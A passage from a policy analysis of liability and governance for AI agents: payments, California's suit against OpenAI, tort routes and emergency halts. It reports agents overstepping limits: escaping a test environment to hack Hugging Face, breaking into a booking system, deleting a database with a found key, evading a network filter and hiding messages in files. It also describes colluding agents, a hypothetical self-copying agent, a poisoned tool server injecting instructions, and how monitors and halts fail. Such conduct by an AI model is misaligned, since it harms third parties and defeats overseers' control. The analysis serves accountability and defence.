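There is a good economic case for making the provider bear the loss. The provider can inspect and retrain the model, which a shopper cannot, and can spread the losses over millions of purchases. If one purchase in a thousand went wrong at an average cost of $280, the provider could cover every loss by charging 28 cents per purchase. But a provider that had to refund every disappointed customer would also be paying for those who changed their minds. A reasonable division would make the provider pay when a purchase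 breaks a limit that a bank can check, such as a price, a model number or a delivery date, and leave the shopper with the risk of vaguer requests.

This division depends on records that the provider mostly holds. Visa requires providers to keep an order confirmation available for 120 days. The confirmation shows what the agent bought, but TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that banks do not yet collect evidence of how the agent interpreted the request or why it chose one product over another. Providers should have to hand over that evidence in a dispute, and lose the dispute if they have not kept it.

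Shops have trouble with evidence too. They normally answer a fraud claim by showing that someone browsed the site from the customer's device, but an agent's visit leaves the provider's device and network details instead. An agent also cannot easily complete the usual identity check, which may send a code to the customer's phone. Completing that check would move the cost of fraud from the shop to the card's issuer. The tokens in the networks' programmes generally do the same, so shops have a reason to prefer registered agents.

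Too many disputes can also bring a shop under Visa's monitoring, which in the United States starts at 1.5% of online card sales. In one of Chargeflow's invented examples, 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agent orders end in a dispute. At those rates, a shop would reach the threshold once agents placed about one order in six. The threshold applies only above 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, so it would not affect small shops, but a large shop might decide to block agents altogether.

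### Why card networks can govern agents

Card networks reach most buyers and sellers through a chain of contracts, though they have no legal authority over the public. Visa makes rules for the banks and other financial institutions in its network. The seller's bank passes those rules on to the seller, and the card issuer has its own agreement with the cardholder. Agent providers now join the same system by registering. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance, even though the agent may have found the shop on the open internet.

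Exclusion from Visa's network is a serious penalty because, by Visa's count, the network covers 14,500 financial institutions and 150 million merchant locations. A disqualified agent provider would lose an easy way to pay at those merchants. It could not immediately return under a new company name, because Visa requires providers to enter its agent registry, supply a business identification number and pass certification before they handle real payments.

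Banks also have their own money at risk. The card issuer funds the customer's refund first, and the seller's bank bears the loss if the seller cannot pay. Both therefore have a reason to screen their customers, and they already employ people to judge disputes. A new network for agents would have to build all of this.

A card network can change its rules quickly. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's agent framework to April 18, 2026, and Visa had issued a revised edition by October. The British government is still considering its own rules. In a July consultation, described in Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026), the Treasury acknowledged that payment law was not designed for autonomous AI and asked whether the law's concepts of consent and liability still work. The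 consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

Agent payments have launched quickly, but the rules for them are incomplete. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents in the spring of 2026, although Agent Pay was already running. Worldpay, which processes payments for shops, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the division of liability between shop, card issuer and agent platform is largely unresolved for anything beyond straightforward fraud.

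### The power to refuse an agent

The objection to this arrangement is that it gives a few private companies the power to decide which agents may trade. Visa's registration process is built for businesses. It lets an intermediary register smaller providers, but even those providers need a company name and a business or merchant identifier. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop has neither. They can still give the agent an ordinary card number, but shops may start blocking every agent the networks have not approved.

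The networks also have commercial interests in the outcome. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes payment companies racing to shape AI shopping while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. A network could favour its largest partners' agents, or refuse an agent that steers shoppers towards cheaper ways to pay. FBT Gibbons expects antitrust law will eventually have to address this power.

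The industry replies that open standards will keep any one company from controlling the system. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, writes that no single company should try to establish who is behind every agent transaction. He cites passkeys as a standard that a whole industry adopted and no vendor owns. The networks can also argue that somebody has to screen agents. In a survey for Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 44% of merchants wanted strong protection against unauthorised agent transactions. Without it, many merchants might refuse agents entirely.

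The reply is only partly convincing. An open standard lets any developer produce a valid mandate, but Visa still decides whether that developer's agent enters its registry. Representatives of Mastercard and Visa also chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing the payment standard. Competition between the networks helps an agent that one of them rejects, as long as they decide separately. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. That could spare developers repeated registration, but if the networks also shared their refusals, one rejection could shut an agent out of both networks.

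The networks could limit this power and still keep most of the benefits of screening. They could publish their criteria and offer rejected providers the kind of independent appeal that ClawHub's publishers need. They could also accept individuals who run their own agents, and set low spending limits for them instead of requiring business documents.

### Payments and harms outside the card system

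An agent can avoid card networks by paying in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that are meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. Under x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website responds to an agent's request with a demand for payment. The agent signs a transfer, the payment settles at once, and no bank or network can reverse it at the buyer's request. If the agent pays this way and the shopper receives the 24-inch monitor, the shopper depends on the shop's goodwill to get the $280 back.

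x402 has reportedly processed more than 150 million transactions, according to Clifford Chance's notes, but volumes have since fallen, and participants wondered whether incentives had inflated the early numbers. Cards will probably remain the usual choice for goods that buyers may want to return. Stablecoins have a clearer advantage for tiny payments between machines, such as a fraction of a cent for a piece of data, where a chargeback would cost more than the purchase.

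Engineers could add refunds to these systems, for instance with software that holds the payment until the goods arrive. Someone would still have to decide whether the goods matched the order and what counts as proof. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but FBT Gibbons notes that most do so only when a court or government requests it. Banning users is also a weaker threat than on a card network, because they can usually open a new wallet for free.

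Some harms involve no disputed payment. If an agent buys the right monitor at the right price but leaks the shopper's order history, a $280 refund bears no relation to the damage. A card network could still disqualify the provider, so it can help deter harms that it can't compensate. But it would first have to learn of the leak, and its records would show only a successful purchase.

Purchasing agents can also harm people who are not disputing a purchase. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes agents that work for different buyers and agree not to pay suppliers more than a set price. If a supplier would have sold 1,000 monitors at $250 each and the agents hold the price to $220, the supplier loses $30,000. Every buyer authorised its payment and received what it ordered, so there is nothing to charge back. The supplier may have agreed to the card network's rules,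 but they give it no claim against the buyers for a low price. It would have to rely on competition law and show that the companies behind the agents are responsible for an agreement that perhaps no person made.

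## California's suit against OpenAI: who answers for an agent's harm

A supplier that loses money because buyers' agents fixed a price cannot recover it through a card network, nor can a company whose systems a stranger's agent breaks into. Both have to rely on the general law, which California is now asking a court to apply to OpenAI.

In July 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own.

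### What California alleges

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke it by misleading users and the public about how safely it tested its models. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly something that harms the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people at once.

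Bonta's main factual allegation is that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew could hack and then, over several weeks, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later, and Bonta treats this as further evidence of poor monitoring.

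| Point | Who says so | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Acknowledged |
| About 700 agents carried out the attack | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Finding of an outside investigation |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Bonta, citing what OpenAI told his office | Allegation |
| OpenAI missed warning signs and misled the public | Bonta | Allegation |
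| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Bonta | Allegation |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the other alleged incidents include attacks on the code repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. Agents also allegedly took data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems. The state had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

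OpenAI has said publicly that the suit appears to single it out. It argues that "every major AI lab" faces the problem and says it is working to address misaligned model activity, according to the Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The argument has some support, since METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them, as Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

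But a common practice can still be careless. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. Unlike that case, California's is not a negligence case, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable may reason similarly.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law to cover a product. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one private platform does not injure the public. The other alleged incidents help Bonta counter this argument by presenting the testing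 as a continuing danger to anyone with a computer on the internet.

California is seeking an injunction, an order to stop the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control would bring it to $200,000, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

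No court has yet ruled on the allegations. In the most recent public development, Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Four routes to compensation

People harmed by an agent can try several established kinds of claim. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that traditional tort law, which compensates people for wrongs, largely fits AI and needs only targeted changes. How well it fits depends on the kind of claim and on who the defendant is.

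To win a **negligence** claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused their loss by failing to meet it. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of that harm, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < PL. For example, suppose a limit on how many requests an agent can send costs $500 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 loss. PL is then $1,000, so a careful deployer would install the limit. But nobody has reliable estimates of P for most agents. Many courts also reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, as losses caused by agents often are.

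**Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness (strict liability). Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. A bill called the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Florida included a strict liability claim in its June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). That theory would be harder to use for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not sold them.

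**Agency law** holds a principal responsible for what an agent does within the authority the principal gave it or appeared to give it. The law developed for human agents, and software is not a legal person, but a court can treat its actions as the principal's own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong information it gave a passenger. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects responsibility for the actions of consumers' agents to depend on how much authority the consumer delegated and what disclosures and confirmations the agent's workflow included.

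**Computer-misuse law** punishes unauthorised access to computers. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. PYMNTS (2026) reported in February that judges are already applying it to agents that act for users. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for people, could limit hacking law in some cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

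The table shows how each route applies to the four parties most often involved. One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI did in July as both developer and deployer.

| Route | Developer | Deployer | User | Tool supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | For poor training, testing or warnings | For excessive permissions or weak monitoring | For careless instructions or approvals | For a badly built or poorly secured tool |
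| Product liability | If the court treats the model as a product | If it sells the agent as a product | Almost never | If it sells the tool; less likely if the tool is free |
| Agency law | Only if the agent acts for it | If the agent acts for it | For actions within the authority the user gave | Rarely |
| Computer-misuse law | If it meant the agent to break in | If it meant the agent to break in | If the user told it to break in | If it planted instructions to break in |

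In Australia, a man asked his agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Under American law, the man would probably not have committed a hacking offence, because he had not asked for a break-in. Agency law is less clear, since the agent was pursuing his goal by a method he had not authorised. The developer might be negligent if it knew that its model tended to break rules to finish a task and did too little about it.

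The customer who lost their place would have to sue over a class worth perhaps $30. If this happened to 100,000 people, they would lose $3 million in total, but few would consult a lawyer. Public enforcement is therefore important for small harms, even when the law would allow each victim to sue.

Developers are often the right party to hold responsible because only they can detect or repair a flaw in a model. An analysis in Lawfare accepts this but argues that it makes little sense to blame only the developer when, for example, a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. But users can be careful only about risks that have been explained to them, and few people who install a personal agent know how often it ignores limits.

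### Dividing a loss among four parties

Several companies can contribute to one accident. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent found a key to PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. The outcome depended on the model's behaviour, the coding tool's controls, where PocketOS kept its key and what the cloud provider let the key do.

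Contracts will settle much of a case like that, because the companies dealt with one another, but a stranger has no contract. In an invented example, a user rents a purchasing agent from a deployer and tells it to keep trying overnight until it has every shop's prices. The supplier of the agent's price-checking tool has introduced a bug that makes the tool report failure even when a request succeeds. The developer has trained the model in a way that makes it repeat failed requests without slowing down, and the deployer has set no limit on requests. By morning, the agent has sent millions of requests to a small hardware shop. The shop's website stays down for two days, which costs the shop $100,000 in sales.

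If any of the four had acted differently, the website would have stayed up. Each therefore counts as a cause under the usual test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a court allows the claim even though the loss is purely financial, and assigns 40% of the fault to the deployer, 25% to the developer, 25% to the tool supplier and 10% to the user. The tool supplier is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

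Under proportional liability, each party pays only its own share, so the shop recovers $75,000 and bears the remaining $25,000. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the whole $100,000 from any party that can pay, and that party must then pursue the others for their shares. If the court divides the bankrupt supplier's share among the other three in proportion to fault, the deployer ends up paying about $53,300, the developer $33,300 and the user $13,300. American states differ on which rule applies.

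Anita Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers choose between these rules or adopt a third, which would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This would help the shop most before trial, because the shop could sue that developer without first working out what happened inside three other companies, and the developer would have a reason to produce its logs.

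Joint and several liability seems fairer to strangers, because the four parties chose to work together and the shop did not choose any of them. It can be harsh on a rich party with a small share of the fault, who may end up paying for everyone. Courts could soften this by exempting parties whose share of the fault is below some threshold, such as the user with 10%.

The harm may also come from many agents that each do very little. Suppose 1,000 users' agents each send the shop ten requests an hour, and its website fails at 5,000 an hour. Without any one agent, the site would still receive 9,990 requests, so no single user caused the failure under the usual test. In 1980, California's highest court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that many companies had made in identical form. Women whose mothers had taken it could not prove which company's pills had injured them, so the court allowed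 them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

If a court did the same here, each user would owe $100, which would hardly be worth collecting. But if two deployers ran 600 and 400 of the agents, they would owe $60,000 and $40,000, which would be much more practical to collect. The shop would still need records showing whose agents had visited.

### A bill on hacking and a warning from the FTC

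Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would hold the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

The bill would do this by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes a separate test for each group. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison.

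The developer test is stricter than the one Hawley had described two days earlier, when he spoke of making companies liable for "reckless" design. Recklessness usually requires knowing about a risk and disregarding it, so a company that never tested its model for hacking might escape liability. It would have more trouble doing so under "should have known", which is a negligence standard. The stricter test removes one reason to avoid testing, but it also means people could go to prison for a mistake, which American criminal law usually allows only for a few serious harms.

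Almost any leading model can now hack to some degree, so most cases against developers would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. That test is hardest to apply to models anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. A tool supplier would be liable only if a court counted it as an operator or developer.

If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI would have had to meet both tests for the Hugging Face attack. But Congress cannot make past conduct criminal, so prosecutors could use the new offences only for attacks after the bill becomes law. Congress is also considering other liability bills, such as the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

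The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, may not need a new statute for some cases. In September, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His remarks suggest how the agency will read the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though they did not create a rule. In private lawsuits, a California law, AB 316, similarly prevents defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

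Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, adds that criminal hacking law may not extend as far as consumer law. He also notes that in 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr for a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer for what third parties might do with a general tool.

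The two positions are compatible if the company that deploys an agent answers for it and the company that supplied the model usually does not. This rule is workable when the deployer caused the problem, but it helps less when the fault lies in the model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that the important gaps in liability remain largest for model developers.

### Unknown, insolvent or abroad

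OpenAI is an unusually easy defendant to pursue because it is rich, is based in California and has acknowledged that the agents were its own. Many people harmed by agents will have none of these advantages.

In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, after he rejected code it had submitted. Defamation law already covers false and damaging statements, but the agent's operator was unidentified, so the obstacle was finding someone to sue. American courts let people sue unnamed defendants and then demand records from websites and internet providers to identify them. (California's complaint against OpenAI also names "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.) But tracing an operator this way takes money and time, and the account may lead only to a false name. Suing the website that hosts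 the post usually fails, because federal law generally protects websites from claims over what others publish there.

Identity schemes such as the Agent Name Service could make the operators who join them easier to find, but they would not help when a known operator cannot pay. If the deployer in the hardware-shop example had $10,000 in assets, the shop could collect at most $10,000 of a $53,300 judgment. Such a deployer also has less reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to this problem for cars.

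When the person or company behind an agent is abroad, an injured person may win in a local court and then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which it may refuse to do. In the allegations against OpenAI, the company is foreign to the German and Australian organisations on California's list. But a large company with offices and customers in many countries will usually have assets that a local court can reach, whereas an individual on another continent often will not.

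In the Fortune opinion piece *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) imagines an agent that nobody controls. The agent, called Lucy, moves money into a wallet only it can use, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running on its own. Lopez, who founded an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, concedes that nobody has documented such a system. Nobody would know where Lucy came from, but someone would still have built it and given it internet access. The practical difficulty would be much the same as in the matplotlib case, except that even Lucy's operator could no longer switch it off.

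### Duties for hosts and payment companies

An agent like Lucy would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for it. Lawmakers could therefore require hosting and payment companies to check who their customers are, keep records and suspend an agent after a credible complaint. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

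These duties would work best against an agent on a rented server. The host can cut it off without knowing who owns it, and the host's records may reveal who paid. The duties would do less about an agent like OpenClaw that runs on someone's laptop, where the only company involved may be an internet provider. Lucy could also move to a host in a country without such rules. Payment companies could similarly miss payments from a new cryptocurrency wallet, which requires no account with any of them.

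Hosts should not have to pay for all the harm their customers' agents cause. A host usually cannot tell what a customer's software is doing without inspecting private data, and it would probably respond to such broad liability by refusing small customers. A narrower rule would make a host liable only for harm that continues after it has received good evidence of the harm and done nothing. This rule would still tempt people to file false complaints against competitors' agents, so the customer should get a quick review, and the host should not have to delete anything until the review is finished.

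### Strict liability for whoever released the agent

Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the agent caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes applying it instead to whoever runs the model, so Google would be liable for a Chinese model running on Google's computers, and a private person would be liable for one they run on a laptop.

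The main economic argument for strict liability concerns harm that remains after everyone has taken care. Suppose a deployer has installed every reasonable safeguard, but its agent still has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss to strangers. The expected harm is $200 a year. If the agent earns the deployer $150 a year, society would be better off without it. Under a negligence rule, the deployer could keep running the agent and owe nothing, because it has been careful. Under strict liability, the deployer would expect to pay $200 a year in damages, so it would stop running the agent.

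The same reasoning can discourage people from deploying useful agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch identifies systems that benefit third parties as one of the few areas where AI creates distinctive liability problems. For instance, an agent that finds security flaws in free software may protect thousands of companies that pay nothing for it. If its deployer had to pay for every accident but received only a small part of the benefit, the deployer might stop running the agent.

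Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, makes the broader criticism that the threat of being sued can discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. California's case gives developers some reason to worry about being candid. Bonta uses OpenAI's years of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it understood the danger, and the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI.

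This criticism applies more strongly to rules based on fault, under which a memo describing a risk can prove that the company knew about it. Under strict liability, the company owes the same amount whether or not it knew, so it has good reason to find the flaw before someone gets hurt. But it may still want to hide that its agent was involved. Strict liability would therefore need to be accompanied by a duty to report incidents, with penalties for failing to report them.

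Lawmakers would also have to decide who "released" an agent when one company trained the model, another built the agent and someone else started it. Britain decided this in advance for self-driving cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act, as described by the think tank interface, shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. That works because a car needs official approval before it can drive itself on a public road, whereas an agent can go online without anyone's approval.

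The deployer is probably the best party to hold strictly liable when an agent harms a stranger, with a right to recover from any developer or tool supplier whose fault contributed. The deployer decides what the agent may do and is usually easier to trace than the author of a tool. People who run an agent at home could have a lower limit on their liability, unless they had removed its safeguards. These rules would not compensate victims when the deployer can't be identified. A fund paid for by other deployers could cover those losses, as similar funds in many countries do for accidents with untraced drivers.

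### Duties or property for agents themselves

Some lawyers want the law to recognise agents directly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes making them "legal actors" with duties but no rights. The aim is to build agents that refuse to break the law. Courts generally cannot call an action illegal unless whoever took it has some legal status, and AI systems have none. With the new status, a judge could find that an agent had violated competition law even if no person had intended the violation.

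That could help with the collusion example, in which buyers' agents agree on a price that no human chose. It would also give developers a clearer standard to train agents on. But an agent without property can't pay for damage and has nothing to lose by breaching its duty, so a person or company would still have to answer for the breach.

Economic standing would go further by letting agents hold money and build up a record. Lopez argues for a kind of credit system for AI. An agent that needed a good record to do business would have something to lose, and money in its account could go to the people it harmed. But owners could use such agents to protect themselves from liability. If the purchasing agent alone were liable and held $1,000, the hardware shop would recover only $1,000 of its $100,000 loss, while the deployer kept its profits. Companies already limit their owners' liability in a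 similar way, though courts can sometimes hold the owners responsible when a company is only a front. A deployer should therefore remain liable even when its agent is liable too.

Courts can also take an agent's money without treating the agent as a person. Maritime law has long allowed someone with a claim against a ship to have it seized and sold, even if the owner is abroad, and American prosecutors bring similar cases against cryptocurrency. A court could treat Lucy's wallet the same way if someone could freeze it. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze their coins, but nobody can freeze bitcoin held under a key that only the agent has. A successful freeze would also leave the agent unable to pay for its server.

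## A compromised tool used by many organisations: who may order a halt

Lawsuits come after the harm, but when many agents share a compromised tool, somebody may need to stop it within minutes. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, volunteers maintain a popular server that offers agents services such as market data, translation and regulation lookup. Agents at dozens of organisations connect to it. The organisations have no dealings with one another, and the server's operator does not know who they are.

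After an attacker takes over the server, the server's replies carry hidden instructions, such as to forward a copy of the agent's working material to an outside address. Some agents follow the instructions, while others summarise the reply for a second agent, perhaps at a partner company, and include the instructions in the summary. Within hours, agents at dozens of organisations are following them.

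日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a slightly similar case inside OpenAI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had passed messages to each other by writing files to an internal service for software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. No outsider had taken over the service, but the case shows that a shared tool can connect agents that have no other link.

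### The first hours

Suppose 40 organisations use the server, the attack begins at 9:00, and at 10:00 one of them notices its agent sending files to an unknown address. The table shows what each party could do on its own.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's publisher, which runs the server | Requests to the server and changes to its software | The server | Instructions that agents have already saved or passed on |
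| Registry | Its own listing and any complaints | New connections by agents that look the tool up | Agents that have saved the server's address |
| Deployer | Its own agents' logs | Its own agents and their access to the tool | Everyone else's agents, including a partner's |
| Model provider | Requests to its own models, as far as its privacy terms allow | Those requests | Agents that run on other models |
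| Identity service | The credentials it has issued | The publisher's credential | Agents that don't check it |

The publisher can stop the tool most effectively, but may be a volunteer who is asleep, or may be locked out because the attacker changed the passwords. The company that hosts the server could disconnect it if someone convinced its staff that the complaint was genuine. Removing the tool from the registry is less effective than removing an OpenClaw skill that people haven't installed yet, because agents that already know the server's address can keep using it.

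The deployer that noticed the problem can disconnect its own agents in a minute, but it doesn't know who the other 39 users are, and it may be reluctant to announce that it has leaked its customers' data. A large model provider is more likely to see the pattern, since the same odd sentence might arrive in requests from fifteen of its customers. It could block that sentence, but an agent that summarises the tool's reply may reword the sentence.

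Reid and colleagues describe defences that would shorten the attack, including a registry that withdraws the tool and quickly notifies its users, and logs that let investigators from several organisations reconstruct what happened. But even if the server is offline by noon, agents at partner companies that never connected to it may still have the instructions in their saved notes. Nobody has a list of those companies, and making one would require each of the 40 organisations to warn its partners, and those partners to warn theirs.

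### How stock exchanges halt trading

Reid and colleagues call financial markets' circuit breakers the canonical model for a wider halt. American exchanges introduced theirs after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all American shares stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The exchanges write these rules, and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves them. Nobody has to decide during a panic whether a halt is justified, and every exchange stops at once.

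The evidence on whether the halts help is mixed. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market reached the 7% threshold on four of eight trading days. A working group that the exchanges set up later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

China fared much worse after introducing a fifteen-minute halt at 5% and a closure at 7% in January 2016. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening. One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who fear a halt rush to sell before it begins and so make it happen sooner. The economists Hui Chen, Jiang Wang and colleagues have used a mathematical model to show how this can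 happen even when traders behave rationally.

The same effect could occur with a tool. If deployers knew that the translation server would stop after a certain number of complaints, those with urgent work might have their agents translate as much as possible before then, and receive more poisoned replies. A threshold would also be harder to choose. The S&P 500 is a single number that everybody accepts, whereas a sudden rise in calls to a market data tool might mean an attack or a busy day on the markets.

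### Emergency teams that mostly advise

A computer emergency response team (CERT) collects reports of attacks, works out what is happening and warns those at risk. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, which was then very small. Many countries and large companies now have their own teams, which exchange information.

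In the tool example, a CERT could establish that complaints from fifteen organisations describe the same attack. It could publish the outside address so that everyone could block it, and tell deployers what to search for in their agents' notes. But most CERTs cannot order a private company to do anything, and they depend on victims to report attacks.

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software, but had no power to order private companies to do the same. Meanwhile, the security company FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy to take over a web domain that the malicious code contacted, and used it to disable many copies of the code. This did not remove other means of access that the attackers had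 already set up on some victims' networks.

The three companies succeeded because they controlled something the malicious code depended on. The outside address in the tool example might be a similar weak point, since agents could not send files to an address that no longer worked. An attacker who expected this would use several addresses.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a much faster system for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job using one of its models and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under training and send the job's identification number to Control Room if they find something serious. The next time the job requests output from the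 model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which arises because that software stores permissions for a short time.

The halt works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into an experiment, because the check happens in the infrastructure that runs the model. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all the jobs it covers lose their permission until it works again.

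A company that owns the computers may still fail to halt a job running on them. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent found a gap in the network filter of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within fifteen minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours, compared with the 35 seconds that OpenAI now promises. This happened even though OpenAI needed no outside permission to stop the job. A halt involving dozens of companies would have many more ways to fail, so they would need to rehearse it.

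OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, presents containment as the main protection during research. The company can accept a system that stops everything when in doubt, because the main loss is research time. The same design would be dangerous for agents that hospitals or payment companies rely on, since a fault in the halt system would cause an outage. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services, which, according to 凤凰网, have separate arrangements for emergencies. In the tool example, OpenAI could refuse requests from agents that use its models, but it would have no control over the server or anyone else's models.

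### When an alarm justifies a halt

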